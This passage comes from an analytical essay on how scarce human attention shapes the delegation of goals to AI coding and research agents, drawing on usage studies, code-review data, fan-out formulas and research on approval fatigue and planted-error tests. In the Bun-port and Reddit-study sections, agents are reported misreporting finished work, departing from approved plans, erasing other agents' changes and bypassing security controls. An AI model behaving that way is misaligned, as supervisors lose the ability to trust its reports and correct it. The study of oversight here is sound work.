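Baum and colleagues propose that principals should write down their reasons as well as their limits. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent answers emails and arranges meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would gain little from the agent. If she only reviewed general patterns afterwards, she might find a problem too late.

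Before the agent starts, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it should hand a decision back to her. Much of this comes from her position, such as a duty to keep unpublished work confidential.

The considerations in the agenda respond to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. Suppose the agent declines meetings one by one, each time for a sensible reason such as a full diary and without breaking a rule. After a week, most of the people it has refused are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. If the agenda states that supervising students is a high priority for her, the agent has a reason to make room for them in situations she never described.

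Baum and colleagues do not expect the agenda to be complete. The principal inspects what the agent did, discovers expectations she had not written down, and revises the agenda for the next round. Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour, or 1,600 in a 40-hour week, and each takes a minute to approve. Approving them all would take the principal nearly 27 hours a week. If she spends four hours writing the agenda, then one hour a week revising it and inspecting the agent's work, the total over ten weeks is 14 hours instead of 267.

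That is still a large saving, but the weekly hour continues for as long as the agent works, and each kind of work needs its own agenda. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a principal without good tools and protected time will fail at this. They also warn that documents and inspection records can create an illusion of control. The proposal works only if agents respond to the reasons they receive, and a philosophical argument can't establish that they do. Where a high-risk agent can't meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues would delay using it.

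### Finishing a migration and increasing revenue

A budget limits what any goal can cost, and some goals, such as "finish this migration", can be completed for less. OpenAI suggests that a migration might be done when the new version passes its tests and the team can still go back to the old one. An agent that meets those conditions after using 60 per cent of its budget stops there. But revenue can always be higher, so an agent told to "increase revenue" has no reason to stop before the money runs out.

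Delegation theory shows that in the second case the principal loses the use of the agent's information about how much to spend. The migration agent's spending depends on what the job turned out to need, but the revenue agent spends up to the cap whatever the facts are, like the worker with a bias of 0.5, for whom the best cap does no better than a fixed amount. The revenue agent may still identify which tasks raise revenue most, but the supervisor has to decide how much to spend on them, and decide again each time the budget runs out.

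A goal of increasing revenue with one fixed budget is not fully open-ended, because its resources are limited. But a busy supervisor may renew the budget when it runs out, and if renewal becomes automatic, the limit disappears without anyone having decided to remove it. Scarce attention can therefore weaken limits after a supervisor has set them, even though it gives little reason to leave them out at the start.

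The two goals also differ in how much they leave unspecified. In a migration, the old system is a detailed example of what people want. OpenAI's sample instruction tells Codex to keep every screen looking exactly the same, which settles thousands of details without anyone listing them. An agent told to increase revenue has no such example to copy. Higher prices and misleading advertisements would both count as progress unless a written limit or the agent's own judgement ruled them out. Revenue may also rise because of the season or a competitor's mistake, so an increase is poor evidence that the agent did anything useful.

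A supervisor can turn part of an open-ended goal into a smaller goal that has an end. "Halve the number of failed card payments by Friday, changing only the retry settings" is a broad goal that an agent can finish and someone can check. But a person has to work out that failed payments are worth attention, or at least judge an agent's suggestion that they are. The limits for a migration might take ten minutes to write because a migration already has an end point. Choosing a good end point for a revenue goal could take days, and a supervisor without that much time may settle for "increase revenue".

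## Whether people are already giving AI agents wider goals

If scarce attention pushes supervisors towards broad goals, people who run many fast agents should already be picking fewer of the tasks themselves. The best records come from coding agents, because software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale. So far, people let these agents work alone for longer and approve fewer of their steps, but they still make most of the decisions about what to build.

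### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

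The figure then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that people may also have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. Either change could lower it without anyone treating the agent differently. The same kind of shift could explain part of the earlier rise.

A long turn can also contain very little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from companies outside Anthropic, reports a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

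Anthropic also studied how closely people supervise Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop checking each step in advance and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but if experienced users' turns contain 1.8 times as many actions, they interrupt no more often per action than newer users do.

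These numbers are weak evidence about goals, because an agent that runs for an hour without approvals may still be working on a task its user picked.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes much closer to measuring who picks the tasks. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, and what counts as done) and execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write, and which commands to run). The model then attributed each decision to Claude or the user.

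On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. This resembles an employer telling a skilled worker what is wanted and relying on the worker to know how to do it.

Claude's 30 per cent of planning decisions is harder to interpret. Choosing between two ways to store a password and choosing which feature to build next both count as planning, but only the second is a choice of task. Claude's share could therefore be mostly choices about how to do tasks that people picked. The 70/30 split is also an average over seven months, so it doesn't show whether people are handing over more of these decisions than they used to.

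Anthropic also counted how many actions, such as reading a file or running a command, Claude took after each instruction:

| Type of session | Actions per instruction |
|---|---|
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | about 8 |
| Average across sessions | about 10 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | about 16 |
| User appears to be a novice at the task | about 5 |
| User appears to be an expert at the task | about 12 |

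Agents do twice as much work per instruction when people hand over the planning as when people keep control of the execution. That is a modest gain for a supervisor whose agents work ten times as fast as a person, and some of it may arise because people hand over the planning on larger jobs.

Knowing the subject has a similar effect. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, but can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when the script mishandles a case. The accountant gets a lot of work from one instruction by being precise about the task, without handing over a goal. The raw gap between novices and experts overstates the effect of expertise. After Anthropic allowed for differences in the kind and value of the work, among other things, each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated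 with 9 per cent more actions, or about 40 per cent more from bottom to top.

The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns, and this is its largest gap. Programs can also start agents on a schedule or in response to an event, with nobody present. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity, and they are where broad goals are most likely. In January, Anthropic reported that traffic reaching its models through other companies' software is mostly automated, while just over half of conversations on its own chat site are collaborative.

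The February study gives a partial view of that traffic, based on nearly a million separate actions. The groups of actions that Claude rated most independent of human instructions included routine checks on computer systems, which scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy, and trading cryptocurrency for profit, which scored 7.7. The trading looks a lot like an open-ended goal, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or part of a test. About 73 per cent of all the actions appeared to involve a person in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

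### One engineer and 64 agents

Some people push agents further than the average user does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year for the translation, but with Claude it took 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's product.

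Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how patterns in one language should map onto the other, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and other agents challenged their answers. Sumner read both the guide and the memory analysis, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Several agents were sharing one copy of the program, and within about two minutes some of them had run commands that put aside or erased the others' unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands, then divided the work among four copies of the program with 16 agents each. For every agent writing code, at least two others looked for reasons the code would fail.

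After that, Sumner mostly supervised the process instead of the code. He had set up about 50 automated loops, each for one stage of the job, such as translating the files or fixing errors. For most of the 11 days he read their output, and when he found a problem he had Claude change the loop that had produced it. Bun's existing test suite had a million checks that worked whatever language Bun was written in, so the agents had a clear test of when the job was done. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the cost at roughly $165,000.

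The agents saved 6,502 sets of changes. Sumner would have had to approve one a minute, even working ten hours a day, so he did not direct the work change by change. But he also gave the agents little choice of task. An agent translating a file was told which file to translate, which rules to follow and what the result had to match. These were still directions, which a loop he had designed produced in bulk, much as the commander at Fort Campbell called plays for a fleet of drones. In one stage, the agents did have a broad goal with a definite end, which was to get every test to pass.

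The port is good evidence that one person can direct 64 agents on a suitable job, which supports the view that people can keep directing agents. But this job was very suitable, because the old program specified nearly everything about the new one. It also took a lot of attention, at ten hours a day for 11 days, or about four and a half minutes per file including repairs.

### Delegated research at Anthropic and OpenAI

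AI companies have more agents per person than almost anyone, and research is less predictable than translating a program. If scarce attention alone were enough to make people give agents goals instead of tasks, it should have happened at these companies first.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

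This is the fastest change in any of the data. It shows that people at Anthropic now direct much of the work less closely, but they can still pick the task with a high-level prompt. A system that found a problem itself and decided how to work on it would be at AL5, and Anthropic found no work at that level. Between these cases, a researcher might say "make training more stable" and let the agent choose the experiments. That is a broad goal, but it would probably be rated AL4, the same as much narrower requests.

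According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, too many for anyone to read everything they did. Software screened every action beforehand, and Mint reports that a separate system sent only about 50 cases a week to people. Each agent at Anthropic must get very little human attention, but the company doesn't describe any of the work as fully autonomous.

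OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account with different measurements. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each human workday. This is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The median researcher used over $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. More researchers now run four or more agents at once.

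OpenAI also found that, in the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This limits how many agents a researcher can run. If each task would take a person six hours, agents work ten times as fast, and directing an agent takes six minutes per task, a researcher can keep seven agents busy. If each task also needs one six-minute intervention, the number falls to four.

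High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The small share is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because choosing a research question may take one sentence and the code to test it thousands of lines. Agents could make many of the choices while writing very little about them. But OpenAI also defines the "research intern" it claims to have built as a system for well-defined tasks under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also interprets the figures as showing that people decide what needs doing and agents take on bounded pieces of it.

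All of this evidence comes from companies that sell the agents. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more, but each chooses its own measure, so nobody can yet say whether OpenAI's researchers delegate more than Anthropic's.

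### Why people are leaving agents alone for longer

Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain the longer turns, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Jellyfish Research did find a jump when people first tried Claude Opus 4.7. The longest turns had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, then rose above 150 with Opus 4.7 before settling near 90 by late April. The jump looks more like curiosity about a new model than a lasting change in how people delegate.

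Other evidence more strongly supports better models as the explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people had intervened less only because they were short of time, the results should have got worse. Sumner also started his port to see whether a new model could do it. He had been planning to fix Bun's memory errors with stricter coding rules, because a year-long rewrite was out of the question.

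Anthropic argues that models could already handle more independence than people give them. It cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things. An agent working at ten times human speed would finish a five-hour task in half an hour, so a 42-minute turn could already be close to the limit of what the model can do. By June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a METR result of at least 16 hours for a newer model, so the limit has probably risen a lot since then.

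Growing trust would explain why experienced users approve more actions automatically. They also keep interrupting, which suggests they are still paying attention. But people who find an agent unreliable may stop using it long before their 750th session, leaving only those who trusted it from the start. Experienced users have also had more time to find the setting for automatic approval.

That setting has since changed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that from 14 August, new sessions on three Anthropic subscription plans start in "auto mode", in which software checks each action and asks the user only about some of the actions it blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* lists longer-running autonomous work as a benefit. Automatic approval after that date is weak evidence of trust, because a new user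 can have it without choosing it.

But Claude Code's new default, auto mode, partly followed what users were already doing. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* (Five Days Until Claude Code Defaults to Auto Mode, With Anthropic Paying the Extra Cost), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's figures. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some time switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about a command.

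Scarce attention explains that behaviour well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. The February study found something similar in other companies' software, where a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

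But people seem to reserve their attention for deciding what the agent should do. 华尔街见闻 reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude asks them to approve, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. We would expect some difference because most single actions are harmless, but users who reject that many plans have not handed the planning over to the agent.

Better models probably account for most of the increase in how much work people give agents at once, and scarce attention probably accounts for much of the decline in step-by-step approval. The two causes also work together, since Anthropic's staff could hardly have divided their attention among 30,000 agents if the agents had needed constant help. None of the data shows that people let agents choose the tasks because they were too busy to choose them themselves.

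### Data that would separate the explanations

A better test would follow the same people over time and record which model they used, their permission settings, how many agents they were running and who picked each task. The explanations predict increases in broad goals at different moments:

| Explanation | When people should give more broad goals |
|---|---|
| Better models | After a new model comes out, with the same workload and settings |
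| Growing trust | As a person completes more sessions with the same model |
| Changed defaults | When auto mode becomes the default on that person's plan |
| Scarce attention | On days when a person runs more agents, with the same model and settings |

Anthropic could already run part of this test. Auto mode became the default for its Team customers in August but stayed optional for Enterprise customers, and Anthropic planned to make it their default over the following month. If Team customers began giving broader instructions in those weeks and Enterprise customers did not, the default would be the likely cause.

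The effect of limited attention is harder to isolate, because people may run more agents on days when their work needs little direction. An employer could address this by randomly assigning half its engineers to run two agents for a week and the other half to run ten, with the same model, the same settings and similar lists of work. If the engineers with ten agents let them choose more of their own tasks, scarce attention would be the cause. If those engineers instead wrote longer directions or left some agents idle, they would be responding to scarcity without giving up control.

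Either test would need a finer measure than Anthropic's planning decisions, with separate counts for picking the task, choosing the method and deciding when the work is finished. It would also have to include agents that run without a person present. The standing instruction matters more than the conversation for those agents, and an instruction written in March may still determine an agent's tasks in October.

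## Whether a wider goal saves attention once the work is checked

Once checking is included, a wider goal saves much less attention than it seems to. Given a single goal, fifty agents working at ten times human speed can do 500 hours of human work in one hour. If each hour of human work takes three minutes to check, checking all of it takes 25 hours. The argument for handing over goals counts the time a supervisor spends choosing tasks but not the time spent checking results, and the formula for how much work each instruction must cover also leaves out checking.

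### A ceiling on fan-out

Let c be the hours of checking needed for each hour's worth of skilled human work. An instruction of scope S takes d hours to give and cS hours to check, and in between the agent works alone for S/v hours, where v is its speed relative to a person. The number of agents one supervisor can keep busy is then

fan-out = 1 + (S/v)/(d + cS).

The more work a goal gives the agent, the more the supervisor has to check. When S is very large, d hardly matters, and fan-out approaches 1 + 1/(vc). If agents work at ten times human speed and checking takes three minutes per hour of work (c = 0.05), one person can keep at most three agents busy. Checking a tenth as much raises the limit to 21. The table assumes six minutes of directing per instruction.

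| Scope in hours of human work (S) | No checking | 18 seconds of checking per hour of work | 3 minutes of checking per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 41 | 14.3 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 201 | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 21 | 3 |

The supervisor gets through S/(d + cS) hours of work for each hour of their own time, regardless of the agents' speed v. This rate can never exceed 1/c, which is 20 hours if each hour of work takes three minutes to check. Two-hour tasks already reach half of this limit, nine-hour tasks reach 16.4 hours, and 200-hour tasks reach 19.8.

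In this example, the supervisor spends six minutes directing a nine-hour task and 27 minutes checking it, so a goal that removed all the directing would save only 18 per cent of the supervisor's time. It might save nothing, because a supervisor who did not pick the tasks also has to judge whether they were worth doing. If that adds one minute of checking per hour of work, checking nine hours of work takes 36 minutes, three minutes more than directing and checking took together.

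Checking time does not always grow in proportion to the work. A program can measure whether 500 web pages load in under a second about as easily as it can measure five. Sumner could rely on Bun's existing tests instead of reading half a million lines of code. A supervisor with automated checks like these can keep adding agents, at least until something goes wrong that the checks do not measure. In other work, long jobs are harder to check than short ones. If a 40-hour job needs six minutes of checking per hour of work instead of three, fan-out falls to 2.0, below the figure for nine-hour jobs.

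Giving an agent a wider goal saves a supervisor much attention only if people check the work less thoroughly or let software check it. The same is true of giving it long directions.

### Three times the code, half as many reviewers again

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

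The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests on average. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests that received | At first | By the end |
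|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total had tripled, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if people have a fixed amount of time for careful checking.

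Human review also delayed work. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. Late in the period, the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes instead.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and developers chose when to adopt them, so other companies may see smaller gains. The study is good evidence that more output leads to less thorough checking, but it doesn't show whether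 goals make this better or worse, because it did not record whether developers gave their agents tasks or goals.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-assisted work. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent in projects that stayed active throughout. That rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before any AI-written changes were detectable.

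*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got such pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' changes faster on average than people's, the opposite of the delay at the company. It suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower and easier to assess. Changes from four of the five agents also drew more comments, so faster acceptance does not necessarily mean less attention.

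The evidence that automated review relieves people is weak. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) drew on interviews with 24 developers who do a lot of reviewing and on a wider survey. Developers said AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up, possibly because the most overloaded teams were the ones that adopted it. The paper also describes a company, StrongDM, that went much further and instructed its agents that people must not review the code.

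### When thin checking is worth it

A company may be right to check less. Suppose an hour of an agent's work is worth $50 and costs almost nothing to produce. A supervisor who spends three minutes checking each hour of work can get through at most 20 hours of work per hour, worth $1,000. At 18 seconds each, the limit is 200 hours, worth $10,000. Even if the three-minute check catches every mistake, the 18-second check is still better unless the mistakes it misses cost more than $45 per hour of work.

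If the worst outcome is useless work, the loss reaches $45 per hour only when nine-tenths of the work is useless, so thin checking is clearly better. But if one hour of work in a thousand causes a $50,000 loss, the average loss is $50 per hour, which wipes out the whole gain. As with handing over goals, scarce attention is a good reason for thin checking only where mistakes do little harm.

### More code than finished software

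If people cannot keep up with checking, much of the extra work should get stuck before anyone can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this backlog among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

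The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
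| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort. When AI does the work at a stage, only reviewed output counts, so the usable amount is min(a, φh), where a is the AI's output and h is the time a person spends reviewing it. φ is the amount of AI output a person can review per unit of time, so it corresponds to 1/c in the fan-out formula.

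The gain passed on to the next stage depends on how well more code can make up for limited human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that it does so badly. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the output of the stage before rises by 1 per cent. If the earlier stage then produces A times as much while human effort stays the same, output is multiplied by

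(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3).

With θ at 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent. Here too, output has a limit that faster agents and wider goals cannot raise while people's review time stays the same.

The drop from code to releases is large, but review is only one possible reason for it. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, a release can contain more than it used to, and the release figures cover only developers who had published releases before. A shortage of ideas worth releasing would also produce the same pattern. New apps became more common in most of four large software marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. If the cause is a shortage of good ideas, agents with broad goals could in principle help by choosing better projects, but not by producing more of the same ones.

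### Approving steps and judging plans

The fan-out formula gives every minute of checking the same value, whatever the supervisor looks at. Anthropic published evidence against this in August 2026 to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

Users approved 97 per cent of Claude's requests to take a single action, but that doesn't by itself show carelessness, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

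Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the clearly dangerous command, so their review provided little protection. Testers caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Engineers protecting their own data might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

Suppose that reading a request takes five seconds and that one request in a thousand is dangerous. If a person caught dangerous commands at the testers' average rate, they would spend just over ten hours approving requests for each one they stopped, and nearly 28 hours at the rate late in a session. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, so if a plan takes ten minutes to read, the same person would reject one about every 26 minutes.

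The comparison is rough because a user who rejects a plan may have changed their mind or wanted a small revision rather than caught a serious mistake. Anthropic also did not plant bad plans, so nobody knows how many bad plans people approve. Still, it makes sense that people would judge plans better than requests to run a single command. Plans come up less often, and unlike those requests, they describe the work in terms the user understands and cover choices the user usually has an opinion about.

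If so, attention does most good when a person is deciding what the agent should do. A supervisor who hands over a goal and then approves individual steps is spending attention on the decisions they are worst at, after giving up the one they are probably best at. They would do better to let the agent propose the tasks and use the time saved to read its plan, as Symphony's engineers did for large migrations. That would also match how people use Claude Code, where they already make most of the planning decisions and few of the execution ones.

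### What people fail to notice

Approving a good plan does not ensure that the agent follows it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026 to study how agents disappoint their users. They read a sample, drew up a list of failures, and had a language model search all the posts for those failures. It found 6,623 instances of 23 kinds.

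In 11.5 per cent of these, the agent departed from an agreed or expected way of doing the work, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3 per cent, the agent misreported its actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unfinished after reporting that all were done. The most common complaint, at 15.4 per cent, was that agents kept running without making progress.

People who post on Reddit are not typical users, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short descriptions of five failures and rated how serious and how noticeable they were. Across the 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious tended to be rated less noticeable, with a correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control was rated among the most serious, and asking for permission too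 often among the least.

This makes shorter checks riskier than the fan-out formula implies. A supervisor who cuts each check from three minutes to 18 seconds will probably still notice an agent that asks too many questions, but may miss one that has switched off a security control. The evidence is indirect, though, because the survey measured what people expected to notice, not what they did notice. Each failure also received only 14 to 17 ratings.

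People may not know how much they miss, either. Before they saw the descriptions, only about half of the participants could recall a specific failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on how people judge risks they have lived through. A simpler explanation is that people can't report failures they didn't notice, so the experienced group includes only those who noticed one.

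Many of the participants' remedies would take more attention. They most often proposed clearer instructions, and they proposed checking the work by hand when agents misreport it. Mittal and colleagues instead propose software that groups an agent's actions by the goals they serve and points out departures from what the user asked for. This could reduce checking time without making the check less thorough, but they have not built or tested it.

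### The strain of approving

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Someone who approves an agent's next step has to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the step might cause. Because most steps are routine, people develop approval fatigue and find it hard to switch to careful thought when a dangerous step appears. The testers' decline from 17 per cent to 5 per cent fits this description.

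Mitchell and colleagues also expect a slower loss of skill among people who supervise agents. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of automated plants get little practice at the work they must take over in an emergency, and Mitchell and colleagues think the same will happen to agent supervisors. This is plausible, but theirs is a position paper that collects other people's studies, several of which concern chatbots or essay writing. It does not measure how supervisors of agents change over months of work.

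Its remedies include having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, planting known errors to check whether they are still paying attention, and having them regularly do the work without AI. It also recommends batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. This reduces interruptions and suits long tasks and bounded goals. Most of the other remedies take time. A supervisor who spends one hour of an eight-hour day practising without AI has an eighth less time for agents, although the remaining hours may be more useful.

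Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. They also doubt that better explanations of an agent's behaviour will be enough, because tired people do not read explanations closely either. This is a serious problem for any arrangement that relies on supervisors reading more.

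### When to take back control

A supervisor could save attention by leaving an agent alone most of the time and stepping in when the risk rises. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies when to step in, starting from the idea that an agent's mistakes tend to cluster. For example, an agent that misreads a failed test may change the wrong file, and the result of that change may mislead it again.

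If each mistake causes 0.8 further mistakes on average, one mistake leads to five in all, counting itself, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If checking halves the number each mistake causes, the total falls to about 1.7. Checking early prevents many mistakes in such cases, and a supervisor who looks only when a wide goal is finished is too late to prevent them.

There is some evidence that mistakes cluster. Yan and colleagues tested statistical models on records of coding agents and on a set of agent tasks with conflicting objectives. Models that used earlier mistakes predicted later ones better than models that did not. They describe both tests as exploratory, and the coding test was small, with 52 mistakes in the sessions held back for testing.

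They then simulated a project that switches between a person directing the work with AI help and an AI working alone. While in charge, the person also decides how much effort to put into checking. They used a learning program to search for the best policy, taking into account the project's quality, the risk, the person's time and a penalty for each handover.

When each mistake had half its normal effect on later ones and the AI started in charge, the person directed the work for only 0.9 per cent of the time. That share was 46.4 per cent at the normal level and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times that level. The fixed cost of having a person in charge mattered as much. When it rose by two-thirds, the person's share of the time fell from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. This led to more mistakes and a worse finished project, but the program still gave the person less time because human time had become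 so expensive.

These results support part of the argument from scarcity, since handing over more work can make sense when attention is scarce, even if quality suffers. But the project was invented, and the percentages depend on the costs and risks Yan and colleagues chose. Raising the cost of handovers also made the program stay longer with whoever started in charge. A supervisor who needs twenty minutes to understand what an agent has been doing may have a similar reason to leave it alone, even when taking over would be better.

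The simulation also assumes that the supervisor sees each mistake when it happens. After a period with no observed mistakes, the policy reduces checking and hands control back to the AI more readily. But a supervisor who misses most mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, would often reduce checking while the agent was still making them.

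## Whether organisations that delegate do better

Competition will push firms to give AI agents goals only if the firms that do so get better results. Nobody seems to have compared such firms with others yet. But economists have asked for decades whether human organisations do better when the people at the top let others decide, and armies have argued about it for much longer.

### Wider spans at the top

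Large American firms removed layers of management in the late twentieth century. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) examined job descriptions, reporting lines and pay in more than 300 of them. Significantly more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from the heads of divisions. Gary Neilson and Wulf later wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that the average chief executive had about five direct subordinates in the mid-1980s and almost ten in the mid-2000s.

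Competition seems to have caused part of this. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, studied large American firms between 1986 and 1999, when freer trade brought in more foreign competitors. They found that competition led firms to cut positions between the chief executive and the division managers, and to have more people report to the chief executive.

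In a 2012 article, *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised*, Wulf concluded that flattening a firm can move decisions up to the top instead of down. A chief executive with twice as many subordinates has half as much time for each, which may create pressure to delegate, but removing a level of management also brings the chief executive closer to the divisions. Many of the new subordinates were also heads of functions such as finance, who can help a chief executive control the divisions.

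The number of subordinates is therefore a poor measure of delegation, and the number of AI agents per person probably is too. These findings also concern the shape of firms and don't show that flatter firms earned more.

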